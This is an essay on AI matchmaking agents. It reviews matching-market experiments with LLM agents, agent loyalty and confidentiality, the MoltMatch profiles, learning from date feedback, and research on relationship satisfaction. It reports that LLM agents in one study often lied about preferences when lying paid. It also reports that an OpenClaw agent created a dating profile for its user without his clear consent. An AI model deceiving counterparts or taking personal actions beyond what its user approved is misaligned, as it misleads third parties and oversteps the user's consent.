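In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether agents can find good matches by negotiating with each other or need a procedure like Gale and Shapley's. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer among the newest models. In markets for jobs, high schools and nursery places, five agents on one side had to pair up with five on the other. Every agent received a fixed ranking and could see everyone else's. The researchers ran each combination of market,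 rankings, rules and model 100 times.

In one version, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. When the program chose at random who talked to whom, at most 60% of the results were stable in any setting. When applicants chose whom to approach, the share of stable results was below 70% in most settings but 99% or 100% in three. With deferred acceptance, it was at least 86% in every setting.

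Under deferred acceptance, the agents also reported their true rankings more often than people did: 95% of the time in two markets where human subjects had done so about 55% of the time. But under another procedure, in which lying can help, the agents often lied and often gained by it. Their honesty seems to depend on the rules, so a dating service shouldn't assume that a client's agent will be honest when it could gain by lying. Only the proposing side submitted rankings in these tests. Agents on the other side can sometimes gain by lying even under deferred acceptance, and the results don't show whether they would have lied.

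*From Preference to Reciprocity* comes closer to dating. It simulates a Chinese marriage market with 50 men and 50 women. Each simulated person meets a few candidates at a time, and a language model scores them from their age, income, education, family background, housing and looks. The person considers only candidates who would be better than their current partner, and then proposes to the one with the highest value of:

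Improvement over current partner × estimated chance of acceptance

The estimate comes from that person's own earlier proposals, with a bonus for uncertain cases so that the person keeps learning. A new couple can break up if one partner gets a better offer, but each couple has a 5% chance per period of becoming permanent.

| Method | Average score partners give each other | Blocking pairs | Proposals |
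| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred acceptance | 54.9 | 0 | 873 |
| Language model pairs everyone directly | 54.6 | 9.4 | – |
| Search, ignoring the chance of acceptance | 55.9 | 17.6 | 16,753 |
| Search, learning the chance of acceptance | 56.0 | 16.3 | 16,592 |

Searching produced slightly happier couples than deferred acceptance, but it took about 166 proposals per person instead of nine. Real people would mind being turned down a hundred times. Learning who was likely to say yes added only 0.1 to the score, which could easily be chance. The researchers also gave one man at a time a model of acceptance learned in earlier simulations, though the people he proposed to could still turn him down. Of the 50 men they tried, 11 got a better partner, 13 got a worse one and 26 saw no change.

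The second row shows the risk of asking a language model to do the pairing itself. Even with everyone's full rankings, the model left more than nine blocking pairs on average, while a simple algorithm from 1962 leaves none.

Neither study provides much evidence about the gap between what people want beforehand and whom they like in person. Hoshino and colleagues gave their agents fixed preferences. In the marriage market, the researchers based the preferences on a survey experiment in China and also used the language model's score for a profile to measure how happy the couple was, so a simulated woman couldn't like a man less in person than on paper. These experiments can test how well a procedure satisfies a given set of preferences, but not whether those preferences are the right ones to satisfy.

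### Whose agent is it?

An agent could work for Ruth alone, as a recruiter works for an employer. It would try to get her a date with Anders, present her as well as it could, and give no weight to Priya, who also wants him. The marriage-market study includes an example of the harm this can do. In each of two couples, one partner rates the other 0.99 and is rated 0.60 in return. The two less satisfied people, a man and a woman, meet and rate each other 0.65. Each gains 0.05 by leaving, which an agent working for either of them would count as a success, but their former partners, who were very happy, end up alone. If each couple's score is the average of its two ratings, the total falls from 1.59 to 0.65.

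Known, Ditto and Bumble's Bee all work with both people in a pair, so they are closer to a traditional matchmaker. Such an agent should estimate whether Marco would be glad to have met Ruth, as well as whether he would agree to meet her. If Ruth wants a few weeks of fun and Marco has said that he is recovering from a divorce and wants something serious, the agent might decide not to introduce them, even though Ruth wants to meet him.

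A platform also has to consider users outside the pair. If it spreads attention, as CoupLink did, it will sometimes show Ruth a man she likes less so that another woman gets a chance with Anders. Tomita argues that users will be dissatisfied when the platform sacrifices them for others, and proposes giving each user the list that is best for them given everyone else's lists. Anders may then rank lower on Ruth's list because so many other women are competing for him that her chances are poor. In Tomita's tests, which included data from a large dating platform, this method produced more expected matches than the alternatives. It is also easier to defend to Ruth than a plain cap, since the platform can truthfully say that it isn't holding back anyone she would do better to meet.

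Ruth can't tell from her weekly introduction which of these arrangements she is in. A service that calls itself her personal matchmaker should tell her if it is also sharing out attention among its members.

### What an agent may say about someone

An agent that interviews both people also knows things that each of them might not tell the other. Pete has told it that he doesn't want children, and Ruth has told it that she isn't sure. An agent working only for Ruth would have good reason to tell her what Pete said, while one working only for Pete might wait until she had met him and liked him. An agent that serves both could keep Pete's confidence by asking him whether it may mention the subject to Ruth, or by not introducing them. If it does introduce them, it shouldn't say that they want the same things from life.

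Such notes are claims about a person who may never have seen them. The safest rule is that Pete approves whatever the agent tells other people about him, and that the agent says when it is guessing. "He told me he loves hiking" reports what Pete said, but "I think he'd be patient with you" is a guess, of the kind that the evidence on predicting compatibility supports least.

The same applies when an agent writes messages in its client's name. Partnership on AI's *Love on the Mainframe* reports that many daters already use tools like ChatGPT to write messages and improve their photos, and that Volar, which has since closed, built avatars that went on dates for their users. Help with spelling is hard to object to. But if an agent wrote the witty messages that attracted Marco to Ruth, he has learned something false about her, and he will find out on the date.

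Hoshino and colleagues cite an experiment in which 3,552 people played economic games. Those who knew they were playing against a language model were less trusting, fair and cooperative. This gives companies a motive to hide an agent's involvement, but it is also the best argument for disclosing it, because Marco would probably have acted differently if he had known.

### The MoltMatch profiles

In February 2026, news reports said that AI agents were making dating profiles for people without their knowledge. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a tool that can send emails, buy things and carry out other tasks for its user. The company Nectar AI had opened a site, Moltmatch.xyz, where such agents looked for partners for their users. An AFP investigation, published in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), describes two quite different cases.

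Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". It made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates. He was looking for love, but he hadn't expected this and said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". The agent acted without his clear consent, though his instruction was broad enough to cover almost anything. An agent should ask again before doing something this personal, and show the user the profile before anyone else can see it.

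In the other case, a profile under the name June Wu used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. If so, this was ordinary impersonation by a person using an agent. That leaves one clear example in the reports of an agent making an unexpected profile for its own user, which isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

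Chong told AFP that she felt very vulnerable and wanted the profile taken down. The profile was the third "most wanted" on the site and had nine matches, so up to nine people may have believed she was interested in them.

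## Learning from first dates

Interviews, swipes and simulated dates reveal little about whom Ruth in particular will like. The obvious remedy is to introduce her to someone, ask her how it went, and use her answer to choose the next man. Dating apps were trying this before they had AI agents. In 2018 Hinge launched a feature called We Met. A few days after two users exchanged phone numbers, Hinge privately asked each of them whether they had gone out and whether the match was the "type of person they'd like to see again", according to The Verge's *Hinge's newest feature lets users rate how their date went* (2018). Hinge used the answers, along with feedback from similar users, to adjust its recommendations.

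A date can supply information that nobody has beforehand. Questionnaires that students completed before speed dates couldn't predict their liking for particular partners, but their reports immediately afterwards explained part of it. It is difficult, though, to use a report about one man to choose a different one.

### Safe and informative introductions

The agent introduces two people, asks them to rate their date, and uses the ratings to update its estimates of their tastes and choose the next introduction. Each time, it can pick someone a user will probably like or someone whose date would reveal more about the user's taste. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

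Suppose Ruth's past dates show that she wants to see about 45% of talkative men again, and the agent has never introduced her to a quiet man. Judging by other women, there is an even chance that she would want to see 60% of quiet men again or only 20%. That averages 40%, so a talkative man is the safe pick.

If she goes out with a quiet man and wants to see him again, the agent can update its estimate with Bayes' rule:

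Chance that she likes quiet men = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

| Does she want to see him again? | Chance that she likes quiet men | Chance that she would want to see the next quiet man again | Better next pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes (40% likely) | 75% | 50% | A quiet man |
| No (60% likely) | 33% | 33% | A talkative man, at 45% |

After this experiment, her average chance of a good date is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 45%, or 47%. Choosing the quiet man lowers her chance by 5 percentage points on that date and raises it by 2 points on each later one. She benefits overall only if she goes on at least three more dates.

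Getting Ruth four dates could take months. Ditto has said that 20% of its matches turned into dates, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ditto raises $9.2m to expand iMessage college matchmaking*. At that rate, a service that offers one match a week would need about 20 weeks.

The service can gain from the experiment even if Ruth doesn't, because her answer helps it choose matches for other women. It therefore has a reason to send her on more experimental dates than she would want. The quiet man is giving up an evening too. The agent could tell them both that this match is less certain than usual and let them decide whether to meet.

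### What a first impression predicts

Post-date ratings are useful only if they predict something after the date. Baxter and colleagues tested whether they do, using three speed-dating samples with a total of 559 people and more than 6,600 dates. Two samples were made up of the Northwestern students described earlier, plus 12 men who dated one another. The third came from a 2015 anime convention in Toronto, where dates lasted three minutes. After each date, people rated their desire for the other person. Those who matched then answered 10 to 12 surveys about each other over one to four months.

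The researchers divided each rating into the three parts described earlier: how popular the other person was, how readily the rater liked people, and the rater's particular liking for that person. The table shows the factor by which the odds of each later outcome changed when one part was a standard deviation higher.

| Later outcome | Other person's popularity | Particular liking | How readily the rater liked people |
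| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made the first contact | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| Met or corresponded | 1.15 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Saw romantic potential, or was dating them | 2.45 | 1.75 | 1.13 |

If a typical pair had a 30% chance of being in touch, for example, an increase of one standard deviation in particular liking would raise it to 38%, and the same increase in popularity would raise it to 33%. Across all outcomes, Baxter and colleagues put the average correlation at .22 for popularity and .15 for particular liking.

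A measure of compatibility taken after a few minutes together still predicted behaviour weeks later. Popularity mattered more for who made contact and who stayed interested, but particular liking mattered more for whether people kept in touch. In one sample with a separate question about meeting in person, particular liking multiplied the odds of meeting by 1.66, while popularity multiplied them by 0.99. The other person's particular liking also multiplied the odds of meeting or corresponding by 1.47. An agent predicting whether Ruth will see Marco again should therefore ask both of them and account for how they usually rate people.

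These effects are modest and concern only early outcomes. "Corresponded" could mean a single email. The surveys went only to pairs in which both people had said yes, so they can't show what would have happened if a lukewarm pair had met again.

### Seven months of changing interest

The study of 208 single students described earlier provides more evidence on what happens after a first impression. Every three weeks, the students, who were in their first year at an American university, named the two people they had met there with whom they most wanted a relationship. They also kept rating everyone they had named before. This produced 7,179 reports, on about five potential partners per student.

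Students' interest in a potential partner usually faded. It averaged 5.2 out of 7 when a student first named the person, dropped by nearly a point within three weeks, and averaged 3.4 in the last report. Some decline was inevitable, because students named people when their interest was high. During the study, 38% of the students dated at least one person they had named, but students dated only 11% of all the people named.

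Eastwick and colleagues then looked at which first impressions went with early interest. Interest was 0.57 points higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived attractiveness. The increase was 0.44 for wanting to be near the person, 0.37 for believing that the interest was mutual, and 0.29 for finding the person exciting, but only 0.15 for seeing them as supportive and 0.11 for seeing them as dependable. Mixed signals went with a 0.30 increase, perhaps because a mixture of hope and doubt strengthens infatuation.

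Attractiveness here meant how attractive that student found the potential partner. Coders' ratings of the potential partners' looks did not predict well who was highly desired, according to a university press release by Nikos-Rose. Eastwick said he would have expected such ratings to predict this very well at a bar or a speed-dating event.

The same first impressions barely predicted later interest. They explained at most 8% of the variation in the last report, down from the 31% mentioned earlier. Adding everything the students had reported about themselves didn't bring the figure above 10%. The best model of how interest changed over time explained 2.4% of the variation, and most models did worse than guessing the average. The researchers caution that they may have had too few reports on most potential partners to detect change reliably.

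Most of these people were acquaintances and friends, and few ever became dates, so the numbers may not apply to a matchmaking service. But they suggest that a rating given the morning after a date could soon stop being accurate. An agent that asked Ruth again three weeks later would learn something it couldn't have worked out from her first answer.

### Attraction as shared history

One explanation for these results is that much of what makes two people like each other doesn't exist when they meet. Eastwick, Finkel and Joel (2023), in *Mate Evaluation Theory*, describe four sources of a person's feelings about a partner. Suppose Marco makes Ruth laugh. She may like him for it because:

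- most people in her culture like funny people;
- she is cheerful and sees the best in everyone;
- she has a particular taste for funny men;
- his joke refers to the evening when they got locked out of his flat.

The first reason contributes to Marco's popularity and the second to how readily Ruth likes people. The other two both contribute to relationship variance, but an agent can use only one of them to find Ruth another match. If she has a taste for funny men, the agent can look for another funny man, but it can't find another man who was locked out of that flat.

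Eastwick and colleagues argue that personal tastes for traits explain little relationship variance, most of which comes from what is specific to the pair. In their speed-dating data, differences in how strongly people responded to several important traits together explained about 3% of the variation in attraction. They allow that all such trait-based compatibility might eventually explain 10%, but relationship variance is already 25% to 35% at a first meeting.

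They also predict that people will agree less about who is desirable as they get to know each other. In one study, classmates rated their desire for a relationship with one another over about three months. The share of the variation in ratings due to popularity fell, and the share due to particular liking rose. Among friends and acquaintances who had known each other for months or years, particular liking accounted for ten times as much variation as popularity. If this prediction is right, the competition for Anders should ease once women know the other men better. This evidence is limited because the shares must add up to 100%, so popularity's share would fall even if its effect stayed the same and particular liking grew.

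The larger weakness is that the pair-specific part of attraction is mostly what researchers have failed to explain by traits. Nearly all their attempts used self-reports, so some of this remainder could be tastes in voices or habits that an agent might still learn. Two strangers also have almost no shared history after four minutes. Eastwick and colleagues attribute their particular liking at that stage partly to idiosyncratic reactions to how one person comes across. This is plausible, but such a reaction is hard to distinguish from an undiscovered taste. They propose having each person evaluate several people who show the same trait or behaviour, to test whether the reaction recurs.

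If they are mostly right, Ruth's rating of Marco is useful mainly for deciding whether she should see Marco again. It would improve the agent's choice of the next man only slightly.

### How little a dozen dates can teach

Even a real and lasting taste is hard to detect from one person's dates. Suppose the agent correlates how funny each man was with how much Ruth liked him. On the Fisher scale introduced earlier, the standard error of a correlation from n dates is:

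Standard error = 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

The standard error of a correlation, after Fisher's transformation, is 0.33 for 12 dates and 0.14 for 52. Suppose the agent finds a correlation of .30 between how funny Ruth's dates are and how much she likes them. After 12 dates, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.33 to .75, which is too wide a range to show whether Ruth likes funny men or is put off by them. After 52 dates, the range would be .03 to .53. If she gets one match a week and a fifth of matches become dates, 12 dates would take more than a year and 52 would take five years.

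The agent would also check many traits at once. If it tested 35 unrelated traits that had no effect on Ruth, one or two would show a correlation stronger than .58 after 12 dates by chance.

In the seven-month study, the researchers estimated how heavily each student weighted 14 traits and compared those weights with what the student had asked for. The average correlation was .02. But with about five potential partners per student, the estimated weights were so noisy that the correlation would have been low even if the students knew their own tastes well.

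### Borrowing from other users

A service can do better by combining Ruth's ratings with everyone else's. It starts from the average user's weight for a trait and moves towards the weight that Ruth's own dates suggest. How far it should move depends on how much people really differ and how noisy her data are:

Fraction of the way to move = real variance between people ÷ (real variance + squared standard error)

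In the worldwide test, a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait raised liking by .27 on average, and differences between people in the weight they gave a trait explained about 3% of the variation. I use 0.03 as the true variance in weights and treat weights as correlations, which is close enough here. The agent should then start from the average weight and move 21% of the way towards the weight suggested by a person's own dates after 12 dates, and 60% after 52. If Ruth's dates suggest a weight of .60 for humour, the agent's best estimate would be .34 after 12 dates and .47 after 52, so it would treat her much like anyone else for her first year or so.

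The agent can also start from the average ratings given by people who resemble Ruth, such as vets in their thirties or women who liked the same men. This helps if people who resemble her in the service's records also share her taste. It also requires different users to mean much the same thing by a rating of 7. Having more users can reduce random error, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about who is similar to whom.

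Pooling ratings from first dates is most useful for learning how popular each man is, because every woman who meets a man provides information about him. A service could therefore get steadily better at predicting ratings while learning hardly anything about compatibility.

### Missing ratings

Ruth can rate a man only if the agent introduced him, both of them accepted and they met. Like a swipe app that stops showing her musicians, the agent gets no ratings for the men she never meets. It can introduce some less likely pairs, record how likely each introduction was and give more weight to ratings from the less likely ones. If a quiet man had a 10% chance of being the agent's pick, his rating would count ten times. This weighting makes the estimates less biased but noisier, and it can't help with pairs the agent would never introduce.

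People who leave a matchmaking service stop rating their dates, so the average rating can rise even if nobody's dates improve. Suppose 100 people go on a first date through a service, and half rate it 7 while half rate it 3, an average of 5. Then 40 of the disappointed people and 10 of the happy ones leave. If everyone who stays rates their next date the same as the last, the average rises to 6.2. Some of the happy people who leave may have found a partner, and the agent wouldn't find out how these introductions, its best ones, turned out unless it stayed in touch with them.

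Researchers can pay people to keep answering questionnaires. Students in the seven-month study earned $4 for each of the ten questionnaires and a $25 bonus for completing at least nine, which 87% did. A dating service could offer something similar, though it might be reluctant to pay people who have already left.

### Charm and slow starters

Eastwick, Finkel and Joel cite evidence that people who score high on narcissism make better first impressions, though narcissism does little for a partner's satisfaction later on. An agent that learned only from ratings after first dates would introduce such people more often. To correct for this, it could subtract a man's average rating from the rating Ruth gave him, but it would need ratings from many other women to do this well. Even then, it might only find men who make an especially good first impression on Ruth.

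The opposite mistake is to drop someone too early. People often report that they knew their partner as a friend or acquaintance for weeks or months before becoming romantically involved. Eastwick's 2026 book *Bonded by Evolution* also argues that attraction often develops slowly through repeated contact, according to The Thinking Mind Podcast. Ruth gave Pete six out of ten after their first date. If the agent treats six as a failure and introduces someone new, neither she nor the agent will learn that she would have been happiest with him.

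The seven-month study offers only mild support for second chances. For about three-quarters of the potential partners, interest never rose above its first level. But the students had named the people who already interested them most, so interest had less room to grow than it would after an average first date. A sensible agent might suggest a second meeting when both people had a pleasant time and neither has a clear reason to stop, but it shouldn't push someone to go out again with a person they disliked.

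### What services have reported

Date Drop, created by Stanford graduate student Henry Weng, sends students one match a week based on a questionnaire, open-ended answers and voice data. Weng says its model learns from which matches led to dates, according to Trend Hunter's *Date Drop By The Relationship Company Sends One Match Weekly* (2026). He has also claimed that its matches become dates at roughly ten times the rate of those on mainstream swipe apps, according to Founded's *How this Stanford student built a no-swipe dating app*.

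Someone who gets one match a week is likely to take it more seriously than someone who can get 20 in an evening. Date Drop's rate could therefore be much higher than Tinder's even if the service paired people at random. Ditto's 20% has the same limitation, and Ditto also plans the date for its users, which could raise the rate further.

Both figures also measure whether a date happened, which depends on what two people thought of each other before they met. A model trained on this will get better at choosing people who agree to go out. To predict whom they will like in person, it has to be trained on their feedback after the date, which neither company's figure includes.

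## What satisfaction in a relationship depends on

Ruth would give Pete six out of ten after a first date, but she would be happiest with him two years into a relationship. To choose him for that reason, an agent would have to predict how she will judge a relationship that hasn't started. Psychologists have asked more than 20,000 couples how satisfied they are, but almost all of these couples were already together when the research began.

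### How researchers measure satisfaction

Researchers measure satisfaction by asking people to judge their own relationship. One common questionnaire, the Relationship Assessment Scale, has seven questions, such as "How well does your partner meet your needs?" and "How good is your relationship compared to most?" According to *Examining the link between social emotion regulation and relationship satisfaction*, people answer each question from 1 to 5, and researchers reverse the scores on two questions where a high score is bad, then average all seven. Large surveys often ask just one question. The German Family Panel, for example, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their relationship "all in all".

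Two partners can differ in how satisfied they are with their relationship. In a German study by Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), *Machine learning meets partner matching*, partners' satisfaction scores correlated at .65. An agent designed to match couples who will both be satisfied therefore has to predict each partner's satisfaction.

Attraction and satisfaction are both feelings about a particular person. Eastwick and Joel (2025), in *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, explain that researchers usually ask about attraction early on and about satisfaction once a relationship has matured. Commitment is different, because someone can intend to stay in a marriage that makes them miserable.

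Staying together is a behaviour, though it is related to satisfaction. In *How relationship satisfaction changes within and across romantic relationships*, Bühler and Orth (2024) followed 2,268 people for up to 20 years. People were less satisfied in relationships that later ended than in those that lasted, and their satisfaction fell faster. In four national surveys covering 11,295 people who separated, the same researchers found a transition point in satisfaction that signalled the coming break-up, according to Research in Germany's *Transition point in romantic relationships signals the beginning of their end* (2025). But some unhappy couples stay together for their children or because neither partner can afford to move out.

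### Forty-three studies in one

*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples. Each dataset had answers from both partners on at least two occasions, with an average of four over 14 months. The laboratories collected 2,413 measures in total at the start, nearly all from questionnaires.

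The researchers sorted these measures into two kinds. Individual measures, such as age, personality or depression, describe a person. Relationship measures, such as how often a couple fights, describe the partner or the couple. The researchers left out trust, intimacy, love and passion, which are hard to tell apart from satisfaction. They then ran random forests on each dataset, as in the earlier speed-dating study, and averaged the results.

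| What the forests used to predict a person's satisfaction | Variation explained at the start |
| --- | --- |
| The person's own answers about the relationship | 45% |
| The partner's answers about the relationship | 15% |
| Both partners' answers about the relationship | 46% |
| The person's own individual measures | 19% |
| The partner's individual measures | 5% |
| Both partners' individual measures | 21% |
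| Everything | 44% |

The same first answers were worse at predicting satisfaction at the end of the studies. Relationship measures explained at most 18% of the variation in later satisfaction, and individual measures at most 12%. The correlation between the best predictions and actual satisfaction fell from about .67 to about .42.

The forests could hardly predict change. No set of measures explained more than 5% of the differences in how people's satisfaction changed over time. If Ruth and Pete both started at 8 and she dropped to 6 over the next year, their first questionnaires probably wouldn't have predicted her decline. Joel and colleagues suggest that change depends on things that happen later, such as stressful events or the arrival of a baby.

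Surprisingly, the partner's answers added almost nothing to predictions based on the person's own. The partner's character may still matter, because Joel and colleagues think that traits probably affect satisfaction indirectly. Suppose Pete's patience makes Ruth happy because they argue less. She has already reported how seldom they argue, so his description of himself as patient gives the forest no new information.

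A matchmaking agent can't use measures of a relationship, such as how often a couple argues, because the two people haven't met. It has to rely on measures of each individual. A person's own measures explained 19% of the variance in their relationship satisfaction, and their partner's explained 5%.

The results apply to a fairly wide range of Western couples. More than half of the couples came from a project that deliberately recruited people on low incomes, and its data showed the same pattern as the other datasets. All the samples came from Western countries, though, so they are little help in judging arranged marriages.

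### The best and worst predictors

Joel and colleagues also counted how often each kind of measure contributed to a forest's predictions. These were the five most reliable relationship measures:

| Measure | Example | How often it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's commitment, as the person sees it | "My partner wants our relationship to last forever" | 85% |
| Appreciation | "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life" | 72% |
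| Sexual satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with the quality of your sex life?" | 71% |
| Partner's satisfaction, as the person sees it | "Our relationship makes my partner very happy" | 70% |
| Conflict | "How often do you have fights with your partner?" | 69% |

The percentages show how dependable a measure was, not how large its effect was. None of the five exists until two people are a couple. When Ruth signs up, she has no partner whose commitment she could rate, and she could only guess how much conflict she would have with Pete.

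The best individual measures were satisfaction with life (88%), depression (74%), negative feelings such as distress and irritability (73%), anxiety about relationships (71%) and discomfort with closeness (70%). An agent could ask about these in its first interview. Education, race and gender contributed much less often (18% to 23%).

The worst individual measure was "ideal standards", which contributed 10% of the time. Random forests can find effects that depend on the combination of a person's ideals and the partner's traits when a dataset includes both, so this result fits the weak effects of preference matching described earlier.

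### Predicting satisfaction with itself

The same person usually reported appreciation, fighting and satisfaction in one sitting, so we can't conclude that appreciation and a lack of fighting cause nearly half of satisfaction. If Ruth is happy with Pete, she will probably also say that he is committed, that the sex is good and that they rarely fight.

Eastwick and Joel describe two studies that show how serious this problem is. In one, Kim and colleagues asked several thousand people hundreds of questions meant to measure more than 30 aspects of a relationship. A single general factor, how good the relationship seemed overall, accounted for what the answers had in common. Eastwick and Joel argue that correlating such measures with relationship quality amounts to using relationship quality to predict itself.

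In the other study, researchers wrote a deliberately meaningless questionnaire with statements like "The daffodil in my relationship is close to ideal". People who agreed more with these statements were more satisfied, committed and trusting from week to week, and their relationships improved more over time. One partner's answers sometimes predicted the other's satisfaction. The questionnaire passed the usual tests for a new psychological measure, presumably because people who like their partner will agree with almost any positive statement about the relationship.

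The 45% is therefore an upper limit on how much those features of a relationship could be causing, and the true figure is probably far lower. Eastwick and Joel cite some causal evidence from experiments on exciting activities that couples do together and on feeling understood by a partner. Couples can work on these things themselves, but a matchmaker can't arrange them through its choice of partner.

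Cause and effect are also unclear for the individual measures. A bad relationship can make someone depressed, and a good one can make them satisfied with life. When researchers measure depression in people who already have partners, they can't tell how much of the correlation would remain if they had measured it while those people were single.

### What people carry from one relationship to the next

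Following the same people through two relationships gives a better idea of how much satisfaction depends on the person rather than the partner. In *(Eventual) Stability and Change Across Partnerships*, Johnson and Neyer (2019) did this with 554 members of the German Family Panel. Satisfaction fell toward the end of the first relationship, jumped with the new partner and then declined again. A year into the new relationship, people were on average about as satisfied as they had been a year before the old one ended.

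Individuals' satisfaction changed a lot, which the average doesn't show. A person's satisfaction in one survey correlated with their satisfaction in another at .42 to .45 within the same relationship, but only at .15 to .20 between two relationships. The second correlation was between a third and a half of the first. It should be similar to the first if satisfaction depended entirely on the person, and near zero if it depended entirely on the partner.

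This is only a rough guide to how much the partner matters. Surveys covering two relationships were further apart, which gave people more time to change, and half the participants were teenagers at the start. Some may also have chosen two similar partners, which would make their satisfaction look more like a personal trait than it is.

In an older New Zealand study summarised by Johnson and Neyer, researchers interviewed 712 people at 21 and again at 26, by which time 70% had changed partners. They concluded that people tend to stay satisfied or dissatisfied from one relationship to the next. In the German data, people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become discouraged, started out less satisfied and generally did worse in the second relationship than in the first.

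Großmann and colleagues tried to use personality alone to predict how relationships would turn out. They had detailed questionnaires from German couples and asked 192 people about their relationships four years later, by which time 55 had broken up. A person's own traits explained 33% of the variation in overall relationship quality, and the partner's traits explained 7%. Both together explained 37%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and measures of similarity added nothing.

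The most useful questions for predicting satisfaction were about how people behave in relationships, including how their earlier ones had gone. General personality alone explained 1% of the variation in satisfaction, and questions about interests or values did no better than guessing the average. If this holds for single people, an agent should spend less of its interview on Ruth's hobbies and more on how she behaves when she is angry with a boyfriend.

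This result may not hold for single people, because these couples had typically been together for more than three years when they filled in the first questionnaire. The questions didn't mention the current partner, but someone in an unhappy relationship may well describe herself as disappointed in love. Großmann and colleagues say the models still need testing on people who meet after taking the test.

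### Similar partners

Many matchmakers assume that people who are alike will be happy together. This is hard to test, because similar partners can be happier even if similarity has no effect on their happiness.

Similar couples can be more satisfied on average even when similarity itself has no effect. Suppose 80% of people are patient, couples form at random, and a couple's satisfaction is 4 plus 2 for each patient partner. Of 100 couples, 64 have two patient partners and score 8, 32 have one and score 6, and 4 have none and score 4. The similar couples average about 7.8 and the mixed couples 6. A matchmaker who saw only those averages would pair people by similarity and put the impatient people together, which is the worst possible pairing for them.

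Researchers therefore have to account for each partner's own traits first. *Predicting relationship and life satisfaction from personality in nationally representative samples* (Dyrenforth, Kashy and Donnellan, 2010) did so with 11,625 married couples in Australia, Britain and Germany, according to The Day's *Similarity overrated for match-ups*. A person's own personality explained about 6% of the variation in relationship satisfaction, the partner's explained 1% to 3%, and similarity explained less than 0.5%.

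Later work has mostly agreed. *Longitudinal Actor, Partner, and Similarity Effects of Personality on Well-Being* used a more flexible method on 4,464 couples and also found that similarity explained little compared with the two partners' own traits. Brandstätter, Brandstätter and Pelka (2018) disagree, arguing in *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* that similarity looks weak partly because researchers fail to account for how often people give themselves extremely positive ratings. In their studies, the effect of similarity grew once they accounted for this. Their finding is a reason not to treat the effect as zero, but it doesn't show that similarity would help much in choosing a partner.

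Similarity in political attitudes hardly predicted couples' satisfaction in Miculka and Imhoff (2026), *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*. They measured belief in conspiracies, authoritarianism and support for social hierarchy in samples of 249 and 312 couples. Partners' attitudes correlated at between .33 and .57. In the first sample, couples who were alike in authoritarianism reported better relationships two months later, but only 76 couples had answered again. The effect was absent in the second sample, with 263 couples after six months.

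The partners didn't grow more alike over time, so they had probably been similar from the start. This limits what any study of couples can show about similarity. If a committed socialist and a committed authoritarian rarely get past the first date, researchers will have few such couples to study. An agent that paired them assuming that similarity doesn't matter would go well beyond the evidence.

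### Choosing a partner for satisfaction

Suppose an agent ranks men by how satisfied Ruth would be with each. Her own traits are the best predictor it has, but they don't affect the ranking because they are the same whichever man she is with. If her tendency to worry lowers her satisfaction by half a point, it does so with Pete, Anders and Marco alike.

Her partner's traits can change the ranking. In the three national samples, they accounted for 1% to 3% of the variation in satisfaction, a correlation of about .10 to .17. If a man were one standard deviation better on the traits that count, her satisfaction would therefore be expected to be only .10 to .17 of a standard deviation higher. The traits that counted most were agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, which would help almost any woman who married him, so the agent would again recommend the same few men to everybody.

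To do better for all its members at once, the agent would need to know which particular people suit each other. Similarity explains very little of how well two people suit each other. Other combinations could matter, such as an anxious person doing especially well with a calm one, but no sign of strong combinations appeared in the 43 datasets, even though the random forests could have detected them. Eastwick and Joel also warn that findings of this kind often fail to replicate. In one large project across psychology, only 22% of them replicated.

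An agent that relied on the individual measures would also have an incentive to avoid introducing anyone with depression, since depressed people tend to report less satisfying relationships. Some may be depressed because they are lonely or their last relationship was bad, and the studies can't show how they would do with a better partner.

These findings don't show that Ruth's choice of partner is unimportant. Joel and Eastwick summarized their study by saying that the dynamic between two people matters more than who the partner is. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What a Groundbreaking Study Using 43 Data Sets Reveals About Relationship Satisfaction*, the psychologist Scott Stanley, who contributed one of the datasets, pointed out that the dynamic depends heavily on whom a person chooses. He also noted that the study used data only from times when couples were still together, so it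 provides little evidence about who breaks up.

Stanley seems right. A partner who shouts, loses interest in sex or thinks about leaving will affect the things that best predict satisfaction. The low correlation between one relationship and the next also suggests that partners matter a good deal. The couples in these studies had also chosen each other, and had presumably rejected the people they found unbearable. A better partner may exist, but the evidence casts doubt on whether anyone can identify that person from questionnaires before the two people meet.

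Ruth can learn much more once she is seeing someone. In results they had not published in a journal, Stanley and his colleague Galena Rhoades found that people were more likely to be unhappy in their marriage if, before the wedding, they had ever seen their partner as even slightly less committed than themselves. An agent that stayed in touch could ask Ruth whether Pete seems less committed than she is once she has been seeing him for three months.

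### The study nobody has done

Researchers could split satisfaction into the same actor, partner and relationship effects as attraction, but they would need data on several partners for each person, as in speed-dating. Suppose the average satisfaction is 7 and Ruth rates her relationship with Pete at 9. She may be easily satisfied, he may make every partner happy, or they may suit each other especially well. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right if they have data on only one relationship for each person. If Ruth had averaged 7 with other partners and other women had averaged 7 with Pete, the extra 2 points would look like compatibility. But those earlier relationships ended, and relationships that end are worse than average, so the comparison would be biased.

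A proper study would interview people while they were single, record whom they met, and follow them through several relationships, as well as their partners' other relationships. It would need to run for years because people's satisfaction is less stable early in a relationship, as Bühler and Orth found in their meta-analysis, *Rank-order stability of relationship satisfaction*.

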